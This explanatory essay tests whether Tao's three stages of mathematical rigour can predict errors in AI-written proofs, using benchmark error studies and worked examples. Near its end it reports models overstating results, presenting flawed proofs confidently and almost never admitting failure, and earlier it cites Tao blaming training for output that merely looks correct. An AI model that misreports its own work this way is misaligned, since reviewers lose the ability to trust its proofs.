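# Tao's three stages of mathematical rigour as a guide to errors in AI-written proofs

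## Tao's three stages and the mistakes he links to each

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, divides a mathematician's training into three stages: pre-rigorous, rigorous and post-rigorous. He describes them in "There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs", an essay on his website from about 2009. He adds that people at all three stages make mistakes when they write mathematics down, and that the typical mistake differs from stage to stage.

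Tao's scheme describes people, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write proofs too. Someone judging such a proof may hope that the scheme will show where to look for errors. Testing whether it does requires knowing exactly what Tao claimed and how strongly he meant it.

### Proofs and formal errors

A proof is an argument that shows a mathematical statement is true by deducing it, step by step, from axioms or previously proved results. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), mathematicians first look for the insight that makes a proof work and then translate that intuition into deductions.

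In principle, a mathematician could write out a proof in such detail that every step directly uses an axiom or a rule of logic. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, argue that mathematicians can agree on whether an argument is valid because they share this standard. Their example is Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, contradict one another. Hardly any mathematician would have expected this to be true, but nobody had to settle the matter by reputation or by vote. The argument had a subtle flaw, and Nelson readily accepted this and withdrew the claim.

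In everyday practice, authors are less strict and skip steps they expect readers to fill in. Klowden and Tao describe both minor and major mistakes in the literature as common.

A formal error is a written step that, read literally, is false or does not follow from what came before, whatever idea the author had in mind. Examples include a wrong sign and the use of a theorem when its conditions do not hold. In a less obvious example from *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026), an author adopts one definition and later slips into a closely related one that is not equivalent. For instance, a proof might begin with continuous functions and end by treating them as uniformly continuous, which is a stronger property, even though each page may look fine when read alone.

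A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof once someone has rewritten it in a formal language the software can process. Mathematicians call this rewriting formalisation, and the proof assistant they use most is Lean. The slip between two definitions would be easy to catch in Lean, much as a programming language can reject text where a program needs a number. The obstacle has been the labour that formalisation requires. Early in 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it the ordinary way, but by August Tao (2026) reported in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI had sped up the process significantly in many cases.

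### The stages, using calculus as the example

Students at the pre-rigorous stage, which usually lasts into the first years of university, work from examples, pictures and rules of calculation. In calculus they learn that a derivative is the slope of a curve and an integral is the area under it. They also learn that the derivative of x² is 2x, usually by following a recipe in which they bring the exponent down in front and then reduce it by one. Many use the recipe well without being able to say what the slope of a curve is.

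At the rigorous stage, roughly from the later undergraduate years to the early graduate years, students start again from definitions. The straight line through the points of the curve at x and x + h has slope ((x + h)² − x²)/h, which simplifies to 2x + h. The statement that the derivative is 2x now means precisely that for every positive number ε there is a positive number δ such that this slope differs from 2x by less than ε whenever h is not zero and lies between −δ and δ. The difference is h, so choosing δ equal to ε completes the proof without relying on a picture.

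Many students find this stage hard to leave. Tao warns in *On requests for career advice*, an older page at UCLA, that people too often throw away their first intuitions and can then process mathematics only formally. He thinks this is a misuse of rigour, whose purpose is to "destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition".

The post-rigorous stage usually begins in the later years of graduate school. Mathematicians again work mainly from intuition, which rigour has by now corrected. To differentiate x², they may increase x by an infinitesimal amount dx, expand (x + dx)² into x² + 2x dx + (dx)², drop (dx)² as negligible, and read off the answer 2x. This can look just like a beginner's shortcut, but the expert knows why (dx)² can be dropped, knows of situations in which a similar step would fail, and can produce the version with ε and δ if asked. Tao's ideal is a state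 in which "every heuristic argument naturally suggests its rigorous counterpart, and vice versa".

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), reads rigour in this scheme as a corrective to intuition. She calls it "cognitive scaffolding", an external aid that helps a person perform a task better, here by guarding against common mistakes. One such mistake, which she takes from the logician Gottlob Frege, is letting an assumption enter an argument unnoticed. Frege designed a formal notation in 1879 partly to prevent this. She also compares a proof to a dialogue in which intuition is the proponent, who puts claims forward, and rigour is the opponent, who tests them. On this view, much of mathematical training consists of learning to test one's own claims as the opponent would.

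On this reading, the post-rigorous mathematician is still rigorous. Dutilh Novaes points out that proofs in ordinary journals are usually sketchy and seem intended to give readers just enough to reconstruct the full argument. The opponent still checks the argument, though much of that checking is not written down.

### The mistakes at each stage

A well-known error in first-year calculus helps to distinguish Tao's first two kinds of mistake. Suppose a student wants the area under the curve 1/x² between x = −1 and x = 1. The student takes a function whose derivative is 1/x², here −1/x, and subtracts its value at the left end from its value at the right end, which gives −1 − 1 = −2. But 1/x² is positive wherever it is defined, so the area cannot be negative, and it is in fact infinite. The rule the student used applies only when the function is well behaved on the whole interval, and 1/x² goes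 to infinity at x = 0.

Tao says that writers at the pre-rigorous stage make such errors because they do not understand how the formal machinery works and apply its rules blindly. He adds that they often have trouble appreciating and correcting an error even when someone explicitly points it out. A student who is told that an area cannot be negative may well look for a lost minus sign and change the answer to 2, because he does not know that the rule has conditions.

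A student at the rigorous stage can write the same wrong line. Tao gives two reasons why formal errors persist at this stage. The student may not yet have full command of the formalism, or may lack the intuition to run "sanity checks", which are quick comparisons between a result and what one would expect. For example, a glance at the curve would have ruled out −2. Typical errors are a wrong sign or a theorem whose hypothesis the writer forgot to verify. Unlike a pre-rigorous student, this student usually sees what went wrong when someone points to x = 0, and can often repair the argument.

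Post-rigorous writers make formal errors for a different reason. They no longer need the formalism to think, so they reason largely by intuition and translate the result into formal language afterwards. Sometimes they translate a correct idea badly and write an incorrect statement.

Tao has provided an example himself. Tao's *A Maclaurin type inequality* (2023) concerns averages of products: given n real numbers, take every possible product of k of them and average the results. The theorem says roughly that if two consecutive averages of this kind are small (say, for k = 5 and k = 6), then the later ones cannot be too large. At one point in the proof of a preliminary bound, Tao wants to replace an awkward quantity by one that will cancel neatly when he repeats the step many times. He uses the inequality

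k / (2(n − k)) ≤ ½ log((n − 1) / (n − k − 1)), for k = 1 or 2.

When n = 3 and k = 2, the denominator n − k − 1 is zero and the right-hand side is infinite, so the inequality is useless for the next step of the proof. Tao had not noticed this case, and an earlier version of the paper lacked the condition that n must be at least 4. He discovered the omission while formalising the paper in Lean. The published argument states the condition and handles small values of n with a cruder bound from a few lines earlier. The theorem still held. The formalisation took Tao perhaps a hundred hours over a month, and the only other errors he found were very small typos.

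The slip fits the third profile well, because the plan of the argument concerns what happens as n grows, and a mathematician following that plan has little reason to dwell on n = 3. But it is also a missed condition, which is one of the errors Tao associates with the rigorous stage. A reader who saw only the faulty line could not tell whether a world expert or a careful second-year student wrote it.

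### Easy to accept is not the same as easy to find

Tao's second profile, of errors at the rigorous stage, describes how the author responds after someone has pointed out the error. Tao does not claim that a reader will find the error without help, so "errors at the rigorous stage are easy to spot" overstates his point. A phrase such as "can usually be detected" is also misleading if quoted without the words about the error being shown to its author.

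The difference matters in practice because a reader looking for an unverified hypothesis has to recall every condition of the theorem being used and check that each one holds, and nothing in the text marks the condition the author forgot. A wrong sign looks just like a correct one. The author may need only seconds to recognise a mistake that took the reader a week to find.

Nelson's claim about the Peano axioms shows that an error can be hard to find but easy for its author to accept. Klowden and Tao call the flaw subtle, and Dutilh Novaes mentions that Tao spotted it. Nelson readily accepted the correction even though it ended the proof, so an author's quick agreement does not mean that an error is minor. Because Nelson was an established mathematician, we can learn little from the case about students at the rigorous stage.

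Pre-rigorous errors, by contrast, can be easy to spot but hard to explain to the person who made them. Any trained reader will see at once that the area under a positive curve can't be −2, but the student who wrote it may remain unconvinced after a long explanation.

A finished text therefore gives only part of the evidence needed for Tao's first two profiles. A teacher can show the student the error and see how they respond, but someone who has only the written proof may have to guess at the author's understanding from the surrounding lines.

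### Local errors in a sound argument

Tao also concludes that an argument by an expert at the post-rigorous stage may contain several local errors, meaning faults in one step or a small group of steps, and still be sound as a whole. This seems contradictory, since a proof is a chain of deductions and one faulty step should make it fail.

A proof can contain an incorrect line and still reach a correct result, for several reasons. The author may write the wrong symbol but continue from the right thought, so that the next line is correct even though it does not follow from the one before. Two slips may cancel, as when a minus sign is dropped in one line and again a few lines later. The author may also claim more than the argument needs. Tao's Maclaurin paper proves its main inequality only up to a constant factor, and when Tao worked out an explicit constant in Lean, it was about 175,000, which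 he describes as far from the best possible. Writing 2 instead of 3 somewhere in the middle of the proof would not have changed the theorem as stated.

All these cases require an author with a reliable idea of where the argument is going. Without that idea, nothing corrects the calculation, and an early wrong sign may ruin everything after it. Klowden and Tao write that a single misplaced sign can invalidate a long argument, but that if the proof has a clear plan for isolating and overcoming the main difficulties, someone is more likely to be able to repair local errors in the spirit of the original.

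The structure of proofs probably helps too. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) cites Tao's distinction between local and global errors alongside a statistical study suggesting that proofs have a modular logical structure. In a modular proof, the main argument relies on what a lemma (a smaller result proved along the way) states, not on its proof. If the lemma is true and only its proof is faulty, a new proof can replace the old one without changes to the rest.

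"Sound as a whole" could mean that someone can turn the argument into a complete formal proof with only small changes. Some philosophers object to making formal proof so central. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that the standard view gets the relationship between correctness and formalisability backwards, and that judging correctness is part of a process that often includes making and finding errors. For someone deciding whether to believe a theorem, the two sides differ less than this suggests, because both accept that a proof must be correct in the end to justify its conclusion.

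Readers at an earlier stage can find expert writing of this kind frustrating. In his 2026 essay, Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in notes by his "much younger (and very frustrated) self". He came to understand how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and eventually sought them out. Tao thinks "mistakes" in human exposition can help a reader, as can apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas, because they show where the author struggled.

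### What kind of claim this is

Tao filed the essay on the three stages under career advice. *On requests for career advice* contains an earlier version of the same thoughts, without the names of the stages or the list of errors, and there he introduces his suggestions as "generic platitudes". The later essay is based on his experience as a very good mathematician who has taught students and read many papers. It contains no sample of proofs, count of errors or procedure for deciding which stage a writer has reached.

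Readers of Tao's essay have mostly been interested in parts other than the link between stages and errors. Dutilh Novaes notes that Tao did not intend the essay as a contribution to philosophy, and uses it to discuss the roles of intuition and formalism. *A tale of two rigours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "post-rigorous" to describe a creative attitude guided by research taste, and criticises universities for having no organised way of teaching it. One reader who replied to Dutilh Novaes pointed out that developmental psychologists had described a similar sequence of preformal, formal and postformal thinking in the 1980s and 1990s. The similarity suggests that the stages are not just Tao's invention, but it does not show that each stage produces the errors he links to it.

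There are only rough figures on errors by human mathematicians. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport estimates that about a third of published, refereed papers contain significant errors, counting only incorrect proofs or theorems that the authors believed to be correct. His estimate is a reason not to assume that experts' errors are all typos. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims. But the essay describes its evidence as anecdotal, and a true theorem may still need an entirely new proof, so the pattern does not show that the flaws were local. Neither source sorts errors by the training of the person who made them, which is the comparison Tao's scheme would need.

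## What the stages would predict about a machine author

Tao's account of mistakes is hard to refute, because a reader can fit almost any faulty proof to one of the stages after reading it. To help someone judge a language model's proof, the stages must give definite predictions before that person reads it. A reviewer can check predictions about four things: which steps are wrong, whether the error spreads, whether the theorem is true despite the faulty proof, and whether the model can repair the step when someone points it out.

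### Predictions that can fail

| Stage | Wrong steps | Spread of the error | Truth of the theorem | Repair by the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-rigorous | A rule or theorem used where it makes no sense, often repeatedly | Often continues until the conclusion is nonsense | The proof gives no reason to believe it | Unlikely, even after an explanation |
| Rigorous | A wrong sign, missed case or unchecked hypothesis among mostly careful steps | Can also continue to the end | Depends on whether the missing piece holds | Likely once the author sees the error |
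| Post-rigorous | A correct idea written down wrongly, often in a routine part | Stops after a few lines, or another slip cancels it | Usually true | Very likely, with the main argument unchanged |

Only some of these predictions come directly from Tao's *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*. He describes the wrong steps at every stage and how errors spread, but he discusses the response to correction only for pre-rigorous and rigorous writers. His only comment on the truth of the theorem is that a post-rigorous argument can be sound as a whole. The other predictions follow from the reasons he gives. For instance, a writer who started from a correct idea should be able to return to it when a line turns out to be wrong.

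Two of the four observations would be enough to tell the stages apart. Errors can spread through a proof at both the pre-rigorous and the rigorous stage, so an error that doesn't spread points to a post-rigorous author. An author who can't repair a step even after seeing what is wrong with it is probably pre-rigorous. No stage predicts an error that doesn't affect the rest of the proof but that the author can't correct even when shown it. If language models often made such errors, Tao's scheme would not describe them.

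The scheme would also fail if the four observations turned out to be unrelated. Suppose a model fails to check a hypothesis in one proof and applies a rule blindly in another. Tao's account suggests that the first mistake should be much easier for the model to repair. If models repaired both kinds equally often, knowing the kind of mistake would not help a reviewer predict whether a model could repair it.

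The truth of the theorem is informative only when nobody knew it beforehand. Contest problems usually ask for a proof of something the setter knows to be true, so the theorem will be true however bad the proof is. A repair should count only if the new step is correct, since a chatbot can apologise and then repeat the mistake in different words.

### Why a human author's writing gives so much away

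Reviewers rarely need to run such tests on proofs by human authors, because they form an impression of the author within a page or two. Klowden and Tao call this impression the "smell" of an argument, after "code smell", a programmer's term for signs of trouble in a program. They say that mathematicians with good intuition tend to write convincing proofs that are largely correct and whose errors are mostly fixable, while those without it tend to leave enough visible problems to make a reader suspicious before any careful checking. As an example, they cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post "Ten signs a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong", which lists warning signs a reader can notice without finding the flaw.

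Klowden and Tao borrow from the mathematician William Thurston the idea that a good proof gives the reader a sense of understanding. It shows why the hypotheses lead to the conclusion, which parts are central to the argument, and which are routine. An author who can explain this has usually understood the problem.

Reviewers can rely on smell because people learn both to write proofs and to reason by writing bad proofs that teachers correct. By the time someone can write like an expert, they have normally lost their elementary misconceptions. Dutilh Novaes argues in *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* that a post-rigorous mathematician is still rigorous. A reviewer who recognises an expert can therefore read the elementary steps more quickly and concentrate on the new and difficult parts.

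A language model can pick up an expert's style without going through the training that normally comes with it. Models learn largely from published mathematics, which consists mostly of finished arguments and leaves out most of the false starts and corrections behind them. Klowden and Tao write that developers design models to produce text that looks as close as possible to a correct human proof, and that AI has created an "unprecedented decoupling" between the outward form of a work and the thinking that used to produce it.

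### Tao on subtle errors, smell and good writing

Tao made his best-known remark about AI errors in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview released on 15 June 2025. According to the transcript, he said that people can usually spot a bad human proof quickly by its basic mistakes, whereas an AI-generated proof can look "superficially flawless". He said the errors are often subtle, but "when you spot them, they're really stupid", as quoted in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, and that no human would have made them.

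A mistake can be both subtle and foolish. Klowden and Tao give the example of an AI asserting that all odd numbers are prime, and a made-up proof shows how such a mistake might escape notice. Suppose an author wants to prove that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. The author writes the even number 2m as 3 + (2m − 3), observes that 2m − 3 is odd, and then applies a lemma about primes to it. This works for 6, 8 and 10, but for 12 the second number is 9, which is not prime. The sentence "all odd numbers are prime" appears nowhere in the proof, so to find the mistake the reader has to look up what the lemma requires and check whether 2m − 3 satisfies it.

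This example does not fit neatly into any row of the table. It looks like an unchecked hypothesis, which is typical of the rigorous stage, but the misconception behind it belongs to the pre-rigorous stage, and no small change to the proof will repair it. The statement is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have long believed, but the argument is worthless even if they are right.

In the same interview Tao said that AI lacked a mathematical sense of smell. He meant the ability to tell whether a strategy is promising while still looking for a proof, rather than the smell that readers notice in a finished one. For example, a mathematician who splits a problem into two smaller ones wants to know whether they are easier than the original. Tao said that a random attempt usually makes the problem harder. He compared the sense of smell to the ability of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing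 program, to judge that a chess position favours one side. In 2025 he thought AI struggled most with "knowing when it's made a wrong turn".

The two kinds of smell are connected. A human author without a sense of direction tends to write a proof that wanders, which makes readers suspicious, but a model can make the same mistake in calm, textbook-like prose.

In 2026 Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". He also warned that AI proofs would always look convincing, whether right or wrong. OpenAI (2026), summarising his comments in March, reported a similar concern that polished arguments can hide the weak step.

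Poor writing is also an unreliable sign that an AI-written proof is wrong. In his August 2026 essay, Tao complains that AI-written proofs very often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most interesting part, or even obscure it. Such misplaced emphasis once marked a bad mathematician, but an AI-written proof can have it and still be correct. Klowden and Tao mention the solutions that AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, produced for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. These contained many redundant or inexplicable steps, but a proof assistant had verified them.

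Tao's August essay also warns that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. If an AI removes the signs of difficulty that human authors leave, reviewers can't use them to find the risky steps, even when every step is correct.

### How his later statements change the picture

The 2025 remark is now partly out of date, because the models have improved a lot. In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that AI tools often make fewer mistakes than humans when they apply standard techniques. On small tasks that he could do himself, he and the tools sometimes caught each other's errors, and he called it "about a tie". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI errors are generally ones no human would make.

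That month, Klowden and Tao still thought that a completely autonomous AI could not resolve deep conjectures. By September this was no longer true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, say that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

Tao's main worry has shifted from whether AI-written proofs are correct to whether anyone understands them. In his July 2026 lecture, reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he said AI was pretty good at producing and checking proofs. But he described 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, possibly not even the people who prompted the AI to write them. Faisal (2026), in *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*, reports that Tao said in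 a podcast interview on 27 November that models could solve open problems but could not explain their proofs.

This makes a given proof less likely to be wrong than it was in 2025, but a reviewer still cannot treat good writing as a sign of good mathematics. It also creates another mismatch with the stages. A human who proves a hard theorem can normally explain why the proof works, and Tao's description of the post-rigorous stage depends on that understanding. If a model can find the proof but not explain it, a correct result is weak evidence that the model is post-rigorous.

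### Arguments against giving a model one stage

A model's writing style and reasoning can belong to different stages, which is the most obvious reason not to assign it a single one. If it writes like an expert but makes a novice's mistake, a reviewer who judges by the prose will place it too high, and one who judges by the mistake may place it too low. Klowden and Tao note that the same AI that routinely makes basic errors can also answer a complex problem more accurately than human experts. Placing that AI in the middle, "rigorous" stage as an average would not describe either its basic errors or its success on complex problems.

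An AI's level may also vary by topic. So may a person's, since an expert in geometry may be a beginner in probability, and Tao ties the post-rigorous stage to a person's "chosen field". But human strengths tend to follow education and research, which a reviewer can look up, while an AI's strengths are harder to know in advance. When Tao spoke to Patel, AI had helped to solve about fifty of the roughly 1,100 problems on a list compiled from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Almost all of the fifty had attracted next to no previous research. In systematic attempts, the success rate on any given problem was perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Even a brilliant solution to one problem was therefore weak evidence of how the same tool would do on the next.

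Even much better results can hide such differences. Tao's August essay describes a trial by First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Experts graded solutions from four AI systems to ten problems from a wide range of fields. Seven problems received a passing solution from at least one system. This result is impressive, but it combines the four systems' successes, so it does not mean that any one of them could solve seven.

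Selection causes a different problem, because the proof that reaches a reviewer may have been picked as the best of hundreds by another model or a person. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 20 are correct, in line with the upper end of Tao's estimate for the Erdős problems, and a grader accepts every correct proof and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer will then see 20 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones, so about 71 per cent will be wrong, all with errors that this grader tends to miss. If the grader accepted only 1 per cent of the wrong proofs, about a third of the proofs the reviewer sees would be wrong.

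The 5 per cent is invented, but the example shows why the errors in the final text depend as much on the grader as on the author. A grader that catches glaring errors will remove many pre-rigorous mistakes and leave the subtle ones, so the remaining proofs will look as if a more advanced author wrote them. Training can have a similar effect. In the 2025 interview, Tao blamed reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, for producing text that merely looks correct. Human authors also discard bad drafts, but they usually learn from doing so.

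A more basic objection is that Tao's stages describe how a person develops. People reach the post-rigorous stage by testing their intuitions and learning from their mistakes. Tao told Patel that a model forgets what it has just done when a user starts a new session, though some of the work may end up in the training data of a later model. He also joked in 2025 that AI would need to go to graduate school, do the assignments and get advice on its mistakes. A model may share some habits with a person at a given stage without having developed in the same way, and the person's development is what makes their other abilities predictable.

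Some evidence suggests that models have a style of their own. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results cited in AI-written proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with those cited in Thomas Heath's English edition. The citations in different AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in Heath's edition, and this held across repeated runs and different models. The AI proofs were more likely to differ from the human ones when the propositions were more complex.

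This suggests that AI could be a fairly consistent kind of author that Tao's scale doesn't include. But the study concerns the results a proof uses, not the mistakes it contains. Heath's edition also represents a single tradition, and other human authors might differ from it too. Only a comparison with many human proofs would show how unusual the AI style is.

### Classifying the error instead of the author

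Even if all of this is true, Tao's stages can still be used to classify individual errors, because a reviewer can work out what is wrong with a line without knowing whether the model has intuition. If the line uses a rule in a way that no reasonable extra condition would make valid, the error resembles a pre-rigorous one. If the line would be correct with a different sign or one more hypothesis that the author could verify, the error resembles one from the rigorous stage. If the next few lines follow from a similar but correct statement rather than the one written, the author has probably written down a good idea badly, as post-rigorous mathematicians do.

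These questions work for a proof with several kinds of mistakes, regardless of how polished the prose is or how many drafts the grader rejected. The categories still overlap. The missing condition in Tao's Maclaurin paper, for example, fits both the rigorous and the post-rigorous stage. Choosing between these two labels may not matter in practice, since either is a reason to try repairing the step before rejecting the proof.

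This reply limits what the stages can predict, however. With a human author, a reviewer can infer from one revealing mistake what other mistakes to expect. If the stages apply only to individual errors, finding a sign error on page 3 gives no reason to expect more sign errors later, or to trust the elementary steps. The stages may then help the reviewer decide what to do about an error, but not where to look for the next one.

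Researchers could test whether models' errors are this unpredictable. They could collect AI-written proofs with at least two independent errors, all by the same model and on similar topics, and classify each error separately. Suppose a fifth of all the errors are blind uses of a rule. If the model has no consistent stage, then among proofs whose first error is of this kind, only about a fifth should have a second error of the same kind. A much higher share would suggest that errors of the same kind do occur together, and a reviewer who found one would have good reason to look for more.

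## Which mistakes graders find in AI-written proofs

Several research groups have classified the errors in collections of AI-written proofs. None used Tao's stages, so anyone who wants to test his scheme first has to match the groups' categories to them. Graders most often report unsupported claims and steps that do not follow. These errors are the hardest to match to a stage, because a writer at any of the three can make them.

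### The most common errors

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) published one of the earliest detailed lists of error types in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 proof problems, of which 52 were at junior high school level, 88 at senior high school level and 60 at undergraduate level. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs and labelled their errors, using ten types and a category for everything else. One proof could receive several labels.

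Four types dominated, and the pattern was similar for all the models:

- Logic violation: a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra, such as concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d.
- Hidden assumption: the writer uses a theorem or operation without establishing its conditions, for example by differentiating a function that may only be continuous.
- Vague argument: the writer relies on intuition, a picture or the word "obvious".
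- Incomplete proof: the writer leaves out something essential, such as one direction of an "if and only if" statement.

The six less common types were proving a weaker statement than the one required, generalising from a few cases, constructing an object that lacks a required property, dividing a problem into the wrong cases, arguing in a circle and ignoring boundary cases. The same four types dominated at every level of difficulty, but hidden assumptions were slightly less common on harder problems and the other three were more common.

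The list itself contains a small error. Guo and colleagues explain that the inequality in the logic example fails when c and d are negative, but it can fail whatever their signs. For instance, 1 < 2 and 1 < 5, yet 1 − 1 is not less than 2 − 5. The example still illustrates the category, so this is the kind of harmless local error that Tao expects from experts.

The weakest models in this study proved only 14 per cent of the school and undergraduate problems and the best proved 59.5 per cent, but these rates are now out of date. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) has much harder problems and now covers newer models. Its current version has 77 problems, ranging from questions for a graduate oral exam to open research questions. Ten models wrote proofs with access to web search and mathematical software. The mathematician who had contributed each problem graded its solutions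 without knowing which model had written each one.

Graders scored each solution from 0 to 3 and could mark four kinds of error: incorrect logic, invented results or references, calculation errors, and conceptual errors, which reveal a fundamental misunderstanding. GPT-5.4 solved 49 per cent of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 32 per cent. Incorrect logic was the most common error, and graders found it in 40 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions. Each of the other errors appeared in well under 20 per cent of every model's solutions. About 68 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions were incomplete, so at least a quarter of all its solutions were incomplete but not marked for incorrect logic.

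*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to find errors in a larger sample of proofs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest, covering about 17,800 theorems, mainly from collections of competition-style problems. For each step, the model wrote a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a matching line of Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Lean then checked each proof for the first line that failed, and a separate language model call sorted the failure into one of ten classes.

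| Class of the first error | Meaning | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | A claim without support from earlier steps | 21.3% |
| Automation misuse | A request that Lean's automatic tools cannot fulfil | 13.4% |
| Invalid inequality bound | A bound in the wrong direction or without justification | 11.3% |
| Other | A failure outside the other classes | 9.5% |
| Theorem misapplication | Use of a result whose conditions do not hold as stated | 9.2% |
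| Wrong rewrite direction | An invalid or reversed substitution | 2.7% |
| Missing case or side condition; wrong example or construction; faulty algebra; faulty divisibility argument | Four separate classes | At most 32.6% together |

Four error categories (automation misuse, theorem misapplication, wrong rewrites and "other") mostly concern the Lean code rather than the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed proofs whose first error was in one of these categories, which left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs. Unjustified assumptions were still the most common first error in the incorrect proofs.

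These numbers come from first drafts, as the models had one attempt at each theorem and no feedback. The researchers had selected the harder problems from one collection, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the incorrect proofs. Reviewers usually see proofs that have already passed some checking, so the mix of errors they find may be quite different.

### How far to trust the labels

Graders agree more readily that a proof is wrong than on what is wrong with it. When several mathematicians graded the same solutions for Schmitt and colleagues, they agreed 93.7 per cent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7 per cent of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic.

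Graders' agreement on conceptual errors was 74 per cent, lower than random marking might produce. Graders found fundamental misunderstandings in about 10 per cent of all solutions. If two graders each picked 10 per cent of the solutions at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of them, mostly because neither would mark anything (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). The comparison is rough, because conceptual errors may have been more common among the solutions that several people graded, but it's a reason not to treat the 10 per cent as a precise measurement.

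Schmitt and colleagues also found that graders sometimes disagreed because some of the additional graders did not know that a result cited by the model existed and applied, so they marked a correct solution as wrong. The main graders were specialists in their own problems and probably made this mistake less often.

People did not check the AI judge's 2025 labels for the ten types of error. They graded 240 of the proofs only as correct or incorrect, and their verdicts matched the judge's well, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). When Guo and colleagues examined the disagreements, they found that the judge was too strict. For example, it labelled some proofs incomplete because they used an unfamiliar theorem, even when they used it correctly. Some of the "incomplete proofs" in the 2025 results may therefore have been complete.

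The Lean-based labels have a similar problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to examine 30 flagged steps from each of six classes without seeing the labels. It judged 13 of the 30 "unjustified assumptions" and 26 of the 30 "theorem misapplications" to be both correct and justified. AI graders make mistakes too, but one of the published examples is easy to check by hand.

The theorem in that example states that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The proof writes n as dk and uses the fact that x − y divides x^k − y^k, with x = 2^d and y = 1. This step was correct, but the matching Lean line named the library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept, so the failure was classified as "theorem misapplication". A reader who saw only this label might think the proof had used a theorem without checking its hypotheses.

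Even specialists sometimes disagree about whether a proof contains an error. In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) presented ten research questions, mostly lemmas from larger works, whose answers the mathematicians behind the project had found but not yet published. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's ten proofs appeared correct, as did six by Google DeepMind's system Aletheia. However, experts disagreed about whether one of those six was valid.

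### One serious mistake in a competent-looking proof

Schmitt and colleagues write that a model's wrong solution to a research problem usually contains just one simplifying assumption or false claim. This often makes the problem much easier and leads to a wrong conclusion. The model may confidently present the claim as a consequence of a "well-known result". Sometimes several models make the same mistake independently, so a reviewer who asks a few of them for a proof can get a false impression of consensus.

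Such a claim led Gemini 2.5 Pro to a wrong answer on one sample problem. The task was to find a formula for N_g, the number of graphs of a certain kind with three edges, for every whole number g from 2 upwards. Gemini correctly calculated the values for g = 2, 3 and 4, then wrote that they implied a quadratic formula. But some polynomial of degree at most two passes through *any* three such values, so they are no evidence that the pattern is quadratic. The correct formula contains a g³ term and also depends on the remainder when g is divided by 6, so everything Gemini derived from the quadratic was wrong.

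This looks like a pre-rigorous error, because it generalises from a few cases and carries through to the answer. But a beginner could hardly have understood the question, let alone calculated those three values. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model, and GPT-5 solved the same problem completely, including the exceptional case g = 2.

Mathematicians who examined the February proofs from First Proof described similar mistakes. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that models would overstate a published result they cited, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, a member of the First Proof team, said it was hard to imagine some errors coming from anyone who knew "what all these words mean". Tao similarly remarked in 2025 that AI errors can be subtle and foolish at once.

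Both of Litt's examples could mislead a reviewer who relies on Tao's stages. Experts also make mistakes in routine calculations, and Tao expects the argument to hold despite them. But in Litt's example, the crucial mistake is in the calculation, so a reviewer who skims the routine parts because the author writes like an expert will miss it.

Litt thinks the models are "not very honest", since students make errors but do not try to make them. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that models knew about their mistakes and presented the flawed argument anyway, though they often could not see the models' reasoning. They also found that the models almost never said they could not solve a problem, even an open one. Human experts normally admit when they cannot complete a proof, so the fact that an expert submits one is some evidence that it is correct, but a submission from these models was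 hardly any evidence.

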